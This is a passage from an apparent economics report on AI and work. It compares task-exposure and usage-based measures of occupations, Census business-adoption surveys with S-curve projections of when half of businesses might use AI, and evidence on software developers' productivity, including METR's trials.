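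The effect of exposure also depends on how it is spread across a job's tasks. Menaka Hampole and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentrating the exposure in a few tasks can offset this. Two occupations with ten tasks each can both score 0.5 on beta. If five tasks are directly exposed and five are untouched, workers can move their time to the untouched five. If all ten are partly exposed, there is no untouched work to move to. This difference is visible in the ratings for each task but not in the beta score.

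In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson look at how much skill the tasks left after automation require. If AI took over a paralegal's filing and calendar work, the job would be mostly legal research and drafting. Fewer people can do that work, so pay could rise even as the number of jobs fell. If AI took over the research and drafting instead, more people could do the remaining work, and pay would probably fall. Two occupations with the same exposure score could therefore see opposite changes in pay.

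### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

Richmond's framework for OpenAI sorts occupations with three questions. The first is whether AI can do a large share of the work. If it can't, the framework expects less immediate change. The second is whether AI would reduce the number of workers needed, even after cheaper services attract more customers. If it wouldn't, the occupation may grow. The third is whether the work could continue with far less human involvement. If so, the occupation is at high risk of automation. Otherwise, it will probably reorganise around the people who remain.

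Applied to 921 occupations and 147.9 million US jobs, Richmond's percentages give roughly these numbers:

| Group | Jobs | Share of jobs | Working time on exposed tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 27 million | 18% | 90% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganise | 35 million | 24% | 67% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| May grow with AI | 18 million | 12% | 72% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
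| Less immediate change | 68 million | 46% | 27% | Electricians, plumbers |

The occupations that may grow have higher exposure scores than those that will reorganise, so ranking the two groups by exposure alone would put their risks in the wrong order. Exposure still clearly separates the top and bottom groups.

The boundaries are less firm than they look in the table, because a language model judged both whether the work needs a person and how demand would respond to price. Software developers are hard to place. Richmond rates demand for their work among the most responsive to price, which points to growth, but OpenAI's summary lists them with lawyers as likely to reorganise. Customer service shows the limits of the third question, because many callers prefer talking to a human, but a general preference didn't count as a need for one.

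Richmond also warns that the framework simplifies how tasks fit together, so it may overstate how readily AI can replace workers. If Gans and Goldfarb are right, some of the 27 million jobs in the high-risk group could become more valuable before any disappear. The framework's fourth question is whether people already use AI for the work, which Richmond answered with records from ChatGPT.

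## What AI is used for at work

Exposure ratings describe which tasks AI could do, but they don't show whether people use it for those tasks. Researchers at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have used their own companies' records of user requests to estimate which occupations' work people bring to AI.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built Anthropic's estimate, observed exposure, from records of how people used Claude in August and November 2025.

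### From conversations to a score

Claude itself matches the sampled conversations to O*NET tasks. The conversations come from Claude.ai, where people type into a chat window, and from the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude without anyone typing them.

A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as at least partly exposed and the usage records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. Personal conversations and coursework don't count. Anthropic reports that they made up 54% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026.

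Massenkoff and McCrory give a covered task full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if Claude assists a person. They then average the weights across the occupation's tasks, counting each task by the share of working time it takes. This example shows an imaginary paralegal's 40-hour week:

| Task | Hours | Could AI speed it up? | Use in Claude's records | Weight | Weighted hours |
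|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising records | 8 | Yes | Automated | 1 | 8 |
| Drafting documents | 12 | Yes | Assistance | 0.5 | 6 |
| Legal research | 8 | Yes | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
| Meetings, filing and exhibits | 12 | No | None | 0 | 0 |

Observed exposure is 14 hours out of 40, or 35%. Theoretical exposure, which fully counts every task AI could speed up, is 28 hours, or 70%.

Observed exposure would also be 35% if people used Claude for all 28 exposed hours but always as an assistant, because assisted hours count half and the weighted total would again be 14 hours. It can therefore reach theoretical exposure only if people hand over every exposed task completely.

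The minimum-use test is also pass or fail, so a task that passes counts the same whether one paralegal in a hundred uses Claude for it or all of them do. Observed exposure therefore measures how many of an occupation's tasks people bring to Claude, but it is a poor guide to how much of the work Claude does. A score of 75% for programmers, for example, does not mean that AI writes 75% of their code.

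Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgement calls at every step, such as how much use is enough and how much more automation should count than assistance. They tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This gives more confidence in which occupations are near the top, but the percentages could still change a lot. For example, the imaginary paralegal would score 50% if assistance counted in full.

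### The gap between theory and use

Theoretical exposure in computing and mathematical occupations is 94%, but Massenkoff and McCrory put observed exposure at 33%. Yanatma's Euronews article *How AI will reshape work* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for observed exposure in computing, 35.8%, along with figures for other occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
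|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 94% | 33% |
| Office and administrative support | 90% | 34% |
| Legal | 89% | 20% |
| Architecture and engineering | 85% | about 4% |
| Sales | 62% | 27% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 60% | not given |

The lowest figure in Yanatma's list of groups with relatively high observed exposure is 18%, for education. Healthcare practitioners are not on the list, so their figure is probably lower.

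Counting assistance at half weight makes these gaps look wider than the gaps in use. In computing, 33% could mean that Claude automates tasks taking a third of working time, or that it assists with tasks taking two thirds. People may therefore not be using Claude for 28 to 61 percentage points of the theoretical 94%.

Exposure also varies widely between occupations in the same group. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, far above the average for computing as a whole. Customer service representatives come next at 70%, followed by data entry keyers at 67% and medical record specialists at about the same level. Customer service scores high because companies have connected Claude to their support systems, where it handles payment and billing problems automatically, and the measure gives automated use full weight. The score doesn't show how many companies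 have done this, and a few large ones could produce enough traffic to cover the tasks of the whole occupation.

Thirty percent of US workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. Their tasks appeared in the records too rarely to meet the minimum. The quarter of workers with the most exposure earned 47% more on average than this group in the months before ChatGPT came out, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the group with no observed exposure.

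Observed exposure correlates slightly with the government's employment projections, while the beta score has no correlation with them. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, an occupation at 70% would grow about 4 points less over the decade than one at zero. Massenkoff and McCrory call this some validation of their measure but say the relationship is slight. The correlation shows that two sets of expectations agree, but neither has yet been tested against ten years of employment data.

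### Why nobody saw Claude authorise a refill

Authorising drug refills is rated as fully exposed to AI, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude doing it, so the task adds nothing to their measure of observed exposure.

They don't identify what holds this task back. Model limitations can explain other gaps, but legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checking are all plausible causes here. A licensed person has to approve the prescription, the patient's record is in the clinic's own system, and someone has to be accountable for mistakes.

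These obstacles would disappear at different speeds. A better model can remove a limit on capability in a day, and a software company might connect Claude to a clinic's records within months. Changing the law on who may authorise a prescription could take years, or never happen. Observed exposure is zero in all these cases, so the size of the gap between theory and use doesn't indicate how long it will last.

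Errors in the ratings may also explain part of the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* points out that the theoretical scores could be wrong. Medicine is the obvious place to suspect errors, because newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues cut the score for general paediatricians almost to zero.

People mostly use Claude for the tasks the ratings suggest they would. Tasks rated 1 account for 68% of Claude use, and tasks rated 0 for only 3%. Raters gave a 1 to only about 15% of all tasks in 2023, so use is heavily concentrated on work where AI needed no extra software even then. Use for tasks rated 0 cannot raise an occupation's observed exposure, however much it grows, unless researchers update the ratings.

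### Coverage and the automated share since 2025

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is the source of the usage data behind observed exposure. It also uses a simpler measure, the share of occupations in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This measure doesn't weight tasks by time or by automation. The share was about 36% in the first report, in February 2025, and had risen to 49% by November 2025. In the first report, only about 4% of occupations had seen use for three quarters of their tasks.

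The figure then stopped rising and was still about 49% in February 2026, because almost every task in the new sample had already appeared in an earlier one. The count is cumulative, so a task stays covered even if people stop using Claude for it. The three-month plateau could mean that use had run into the obstacles behind the refill example. It could equally mean that people were using Claude far more for tasks already on the list, which would not change the count.

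The automated share has moved less on Claude.ai than in the API. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, such as "translate this document". It counts a conversation as augmentation, called complementary use here, if the user works through the task with Claude, checks work with it or asks it to explain something. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) puts the complementary share on Claude.ai at 57% in January 2025 and 52% a year later, and PPC Land puts it at 53% in February 2026. The automated share therefore rose from 43% to 48%, then fell to 47%.

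These labels describe single conversations, not what happens to a job. If a paralegal asks Claude to translate a letter and then spends the afternoon working on the case, the conversation counts as automated, but she is still doing her job.

Anthropic found in September 2025 that 77% of business use of its API was automated. By February 2026 that share had fallen sharply. PPC Land attributes this to how Anthropic's system classifies workflows, so the drop may not mean that companies put people back in charge. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for long programming assignments, had become a large part of API traffic. It splits an assignment into many small requests, and the system labels each one as a separate task. A programmer might give a single instruction and leave Claude to work for an hour, but the records would contain dozens of fragments, some of which may not look like automation.

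The latest Index report, from June 2026, gives no new figure for coverage or for the overall automated share. Anthropic changed its methods for that report because chat transcripts no longer captured how people were using Claude. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chats, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median chat that produced a blog post had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single instruction from a person. The nearly flat automated share on Claude.ai probably understates the change, because the most automated work has been moving elsewhere.

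Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely by itself. Their estimates were consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, partly because no worker does every task on an occupation's list and partly because the sample leans towards enthusiasts. About 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

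### Microsoft's measure

*Working with AI: Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used 200,000 conversations to produce the Copilot scores that Broady and colleagues compared with the 2013 forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes their method. The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks, and then linked those activities to tasks and occupations.

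Anthropic's score is higher when Claude works without a person, regardless of how well it does the work. Microsoft's score depends on how often Copilot succeeded, and it requires Copilot to have done or helped with at least a moderate part of the activity. Using broad activities makes the matching easier but can credit an occupation with work very different from its own, as when Eloundou and colleagues applied a rating for online sales to casino cashiers.

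Despite these differences, both measures place customer service near the top. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's researchers warned against equating what AI can do with automation. Microsoft's data is mostly from 2024, so it is about a year older than Anthropic's.

Richmond's framework used OpenAI's records to check whether people already use ChatGPT for an occupation's work. Each company has records only of its own customers, so if a law firm switched from Copilot to Claude, Anthropic's figure for legal work would rise and Microsoft's would fall, even if the firm's lawyers worked exactly as before.

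### Guessed occupations and graded success

None of these records reliably shows a user's job. If a shop owner asks Claude to review a lease, the conversation is counted as legal work. A lawyer might have lost that work, or the owner might never have paid a lawyer to do it. The 20% figure for legal occupations combines both cases with lawyers' and paralegals' own use of AI.

People may use AI for tasks that O*NET lists under other occupations. Managers were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks were only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mainly for other kinds of work. Conversely, part of a rise in "management" tasks on Claude.ai in early 2026 came from people answering customers' questions.

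Massenkoff and McCrory's score also counts failed attempts the same as successful ones. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic recalculated how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting tasks by success rate and by importance to the job. Data entry keyers and database architects still scored high. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. These results are for models from late 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

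Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than newer users, and roughly 4 points more likely after adjusting for their tasks, countries and choice of model. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. In either case, an influx of new users can increase recorded use faster than it increases the amount of work done well.

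Anthropic sells the product and also uses it to classify the conversations and grade the results. The company publishes its scores for each task and occupation, so outsiders can check the averaging and try other weights. They cannot check how conversations were matched to tasks, because the conversations are private. It isn't obvious which way any bias would run, since high figures help to sell AI and low ones calm people who fear for their jobs.

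Even perfect matching of conversations to tasks would miss changes in how a workplace divides its tasks. A conversation log can show that Claude drafted a contract, but not that the firm then gave one paralegal work that two used to do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

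### The government's four categories

In August 2026 BLS combined five existing measures to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high AI exposure. Three of the measures are theoretical: the ability-based index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and those by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the half-the-time test. The other two are the Claude and Copilot measures.

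The five scores are on different scales, so BLS converted each into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the midpoint of the two usage ranks. An occupation that ranked above 90% of others on Claude use and above 50% on Copilot use would get a combined usage rank of 0.7. A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar theoretical and usage ranks. BLS estimated about 5% of the ranks because some measures didn't cover every occupation.

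Three of the five measures depend on the same test, so they are not independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed the test from Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed. If that test is wrong about an occupation, combining the measures won't fully correct the mistake. The theoretical measures are also based on AI no more capable than the systems of mid-2023.

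Occupations in the low category aren't necessarily safe from future technology, so the BLS warning against treating exposure as a forecast applies to them too. The categories also don't separate automation from complementary use. Anthropic's scores make that distinction by giving complementary use half weight, but most of it is lost when BLS converts the scores to ranks and combines them with Microsoft's.

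The ranks also don't show progress that affects every occupation equally. If AI became twice as useful for every occupation's tasks over the next year, each occupation would keep the same rank and category.

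## How fast AI use has spread across sectors

Records from Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT each cover one company's customers, so they cannot show how many employers use AI. The US Census Bureau has asked employers this since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the latest results, 25.0% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks and 28.2% expected to use it within six months, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Surveys of US workers and executives give much higher figures.

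### One survey, three wordings

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau splits them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business reports every 12 weeks for a year (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025).

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. A building firm whose office manager drafted emails with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped to about 17%. The new wording raised the figure by roughly as much as the next 11 months of growth did, so a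 chart that joins the two series greatly overstates the speed of adoption.

In October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the Bureau reworded the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The rate of use was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it, so the effect looks small so far. The share of businesses answering that they did not know rose to 13.9%, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established a link to the new name.

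Small movements in the series can mislead. In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies retreating from AI, with use among firms of 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12%. In Willison's update, which uses the broader question, use among those firms was around 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October.

Businesses used to overestimate how fast they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reported from a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Their expectations for the first half of 2025 were about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The share is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. If their current prediction is too low by the same amount, the share will pass 30% in spring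 2027.

### Sectors and firm sizes

| Sector | 2025, "producing goods or services" | 2026, "any business function" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Professional services | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| All businesses | about 9% | 19.8% |

The 2025 sector rates come from TechTarget. Most of the 2026 rates are for late April and come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which also gives a rate of around 14% for retail. The professional services rate comes from another 2026 count, reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads. In that count, the rates for information and finance were two to four points higher than in the table.

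The rate of AI use in finance nearly tripled between the two columns, while the rate in the information sector rose by only about 70%. Health care went from slightly below the national rate to slightly above it. Some of the increase is real growth over the year, but the pattern also suggests that banks and clinics were already using AI for correspondence, records and marketing, which the old question left out.

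Health care has stayed above the national rate since then, but its lead has shrunk from an average of 2.9 percentage points in the first 12 weeks of the new wording to 1.8 points in the 12 weeks to early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The sector includes child care as well as hospitals. Nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

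Sectors also don't match the four fields in this report. The "professional services" sector includes accountants, engineers and IT consultancies as well as law firms. Many programmers work outside the information sector, and nearly every sector employs customer service representatives. Surveys of developers, lawyers and physicians are a better guide to those occupations.

AI use varies about as much by firm size as by sector. Averaged over six surveys to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 21.1% of those with five to nine. The share was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees, where the person answering the survey is often the person who would use the AI. In the information sector, 77% of the largest firms use it.

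### Why workers report more use than businesses

At the end of 2025, five measures of AI use at work gave very different results:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work, Hartley and colleagues | mid-to-high 30s |
| Workers who use generative AI for work, Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
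| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |

The first two figures come from the same answers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues got 18% by counting every firm equally and 32% by weighting firms by employment. Suppose a town has 90 firms with five workers each and ten firms with 200 each. If nine of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, 14% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 43% of the town's workers. The weighted figure is more useful for questions about jobs.

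Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) ran one of the two surveys of individual workers' AI use, which they report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run the other, the Real-Time Population Survey of adults aged 18 to 64, which includes the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

The 41% of workers who use AI is hard to reconcile with the weighted Census figure of 32%. The Census figure counts everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never use AI, so it should be the higher of the two. If both surveys were accurate and covered the same workers, at least 9% of workers would be using AI at firms that reported none. Some probably do, through personal accounts that the person filling in the Census form doesn't know about. The Census survey also leaves out public employees such as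 state school teachers. The two-week window explains little of the gap, because most people who use AI for work use it every week.

Executives may instead overstate their firms' AI use, because they count a pilot project in one department or don't want to admit that the company has no AI. TechInformed reported that the Federal Reserve listed this bias among the reasons for the gap between survey results, along with differences in how much use respondents think is enough to count. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, who themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

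Adoption figures are higher still when they include personal use. In August 2026, 60.8% of working-age adults used generative AI for some purpose, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the results of the Real-Time Population Survey. That figure includes people who plan a holiday with ChatGPT but never use AI at work.

In the same survey, the adoption rate of generative AI for work rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* series. By August 2026 it had fallen to 40.5%. The rate also dipped in late 2024 before rising again, so one low quarter may be noise, but the Census rate kept rising through summer 2026.

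Workers' reported use of AI also varies by sector. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,068 US workers in August 2025. According to eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?*, 76% of those in technology used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 58% in finance, 57% in professional services, 37% in health care and 33% in retail. These figures include occasional users. Only about a third of finance and professional services workers used AI a few times a week.

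### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming date each technology from its first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in November 2022. After two years, 39.5% of adults were using generative AI at home or at work. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and personal computers 20% after three, according to CFO Dive.

In late 2024, Bick and colleagues found that generative AI was spreading through workplaces only about as fast as the personal computer had. They now report in their tracker that it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took, which implies that computers needed a decade or more to reach that share.

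Generative AI was easier to adopt than computers were in the 1980s, when an office had to buy a machine for every new user. Office workers already had the computers and internet connections it needs, and many of them could try it for free. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* makes this point and adds that computers and the internet took decades to have their full effect on workplaces, because firms also had to invest and change their habits.

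Finance and professional services have some of the highest rates of AI use of any sector in the Census data. Brookings had expected privacy rules and liability to constrain law, finance and medicine more than software. Regulation evidently hasn't stopped finance and professional services firms from starting to use AI, though it may limit what they use it for.

### When half of businesses might use AI

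In the 24 Census readings that use the "any business function" wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a gain of 7.3 points in 46 weeks. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 50% after another 160 weeks, in October 2029. A line fitted through all 24 readings has almost the same slope.

New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts decide. The standard version is the logistic curve:

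p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p is the share of businesses using AI at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The quantity ln(p / (K − p)) rises in a straight line over time, so two readings and a ceiling determine the curve. With a ceiling of 100%, it rose from −1.56 to −1.12 in 46 weeks. At the same pace, it would reach zero after another 116 weeks, in December 2028, when half of businesses would be using AI.

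The projected date depends on the assumed ceiling and on which months are used to estimate the growth rate. AI use rose by 2.5 points between November and April, then by 5.1 points between early May and early October.

| Curve | At the pace since November 2025 | At the pace since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | late 2029 | late 2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | late 2028 | spring 2028 |
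| S-curve, ceiling 80% | early 2029 | mid-2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | late 2029 | early 2029 |
| S-curve, ceiling 50% or lower | never | never |

Nobody knows what share of businesses will eventually use AI. The 77% rate among large information firms suggests that the share will be high for companies of that kind. But most businesses are small, growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees, and in spring 2026 only about 17% of retailers expected to be using AI within six months.

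Earlier extrapolations from the same survey would have been far off. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to responses under the old wording and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg estimated the date of the change from the data, so the exact date is uncertain. In August 2024, when about 5% of businesses used AI, extending the first line would have put adoption at half of businesses around 2062. A year later, extending the second line would have put it around 2034.

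FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure comes from payment records, and the businesses in them are not a representative sample like the Census Bureau's.

### Hours of work

Even if half of businesses used AI in 2028, it might be involved in only a small part of their work. In August 2026 the Real-Time Population Survey found that workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI and saved time equal to 2.1% of all working hours. If the 40.5% of workers who used it worked average hours, they spent on average about five hours of a 40-hour week using it and saved about two.

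AI use is also limited within occupations. In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The drop is much steeper for individual tasks. In more than 40% of tasks, at least 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it, but at least half do so in under 3% of tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), whose research produced those figures, found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use, but far from all of it. People with very similar jobs often differ in whether they use AI.

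*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, a survey of businesses by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers more than the yes-or-no question in the Census survey. It includes the percentage of staff using AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it.

The share of working hours spent using AI gives a later and much less certain date for reaching 50% than the share of businesses using it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of hours rose from 4.1% in about the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, workers would be using AI for half of all hours around 2036. Using August's 5.3% as the last data point instead of 6.3% moves the date to about 2048. A straight line through 4.1% and 6.3% would reach half around 2061.

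These are hours in which a person uses AI, not hours that AI has taken over. A paralegal who spends an hour checking a draft Claude wrote has used AI for the whole hour but may have saved 20 minutes or none. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

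## Software

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, and people who write software have gone furthest in giving whole projects to AI. Research on AI in software goes out of date quickly. In a trial of early-2025 tools, experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI, but in May 2026 one engineer used AI to translate a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days.

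### Programmers and developers

US statistics count computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. Programmers write, test and correct code to someone else's specification. Developers work out what users need and design the program, and they usually write much of the code as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects 267,700 more developers over the decade, a rise of 15.8%. That implies there were about 1.69 million developers in 2024, when programmers held about 121,000 jobs.

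AI now does more of the programmer's job than the developer's:

| Task | Mainly whose job | What AI does in the most advanced projects |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a specification | Programmers | Writes most of it |
| Translating code into another language | Programmers | Translates whole programs under supervision |
| Testing and fixing errors | Both | Runs the tests, reads the errors and writes fixes |
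| Reviewing changes | Developers | Looks for bugs, while people decide what to accept |
| Designing the program | Developers | Helps to work out a plan with a person |
| Deciding what to build | Developers | Little |

Most developers also write code, so AI affects them too, but they have other work to move to.

### From Copilot to METR's trial

GitHub, the Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, released its Copilot assistant in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next few lines as a person typed. In a 2023 experiment, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a very basic web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. The experiment probably overstated the AI's benefit, because web servers like that one are common in the code that language models learn from. A later trial by Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speedup.

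Field experiments on real work found output gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured it in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before accepting it. AI can raise all of these counts without developers getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed"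 or "AI not allowed". The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

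| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Screen recordings suggest that developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code, and that better models might reverse the result even in the setting they studied. With only 16 developers, the estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

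### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI allowed and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

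METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

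An experiment can miss a large effect if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. AI saves 20 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the six tasks where AI makes no difference, the experiment finds no saving.

The 2025 trial that found a slowdown could not be repeated properly a year later, because too many developers had come to depend on the tools. Some developers never finished the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Timing the work also became harder, since some developers did something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a long assignment by itself) worked on the task.

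### Speed and volume in 2026

METR's next design compares AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from changing the model alone. An AI can check its own progress on this kind of task because a program's running time is easy to measure, but much of a developer's work has no comparable measure.

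Developers' estimates are higher. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been about their speed.

The gap between speed and value also appears in company records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with those at firms that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck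 was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

Extra review can offset some of the time AI saves in writing code. If a change takes six hours to write and two to review, and AI halves the writing time but adds an hour of review, the total falls from eight hours to six, a saving of 25%. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that tracks engineering work. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains.

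There is no good national figure for how much code AI writes. METR put Claude Code's share at about 4% of GitHub commits, or saved changes, in February 2026. That figure leaves out every other AI tool, and commits vary from one line to thousands. In some projects, AI already writes almost all the code.

### Two rewrites

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose rules prevent many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work step by step.

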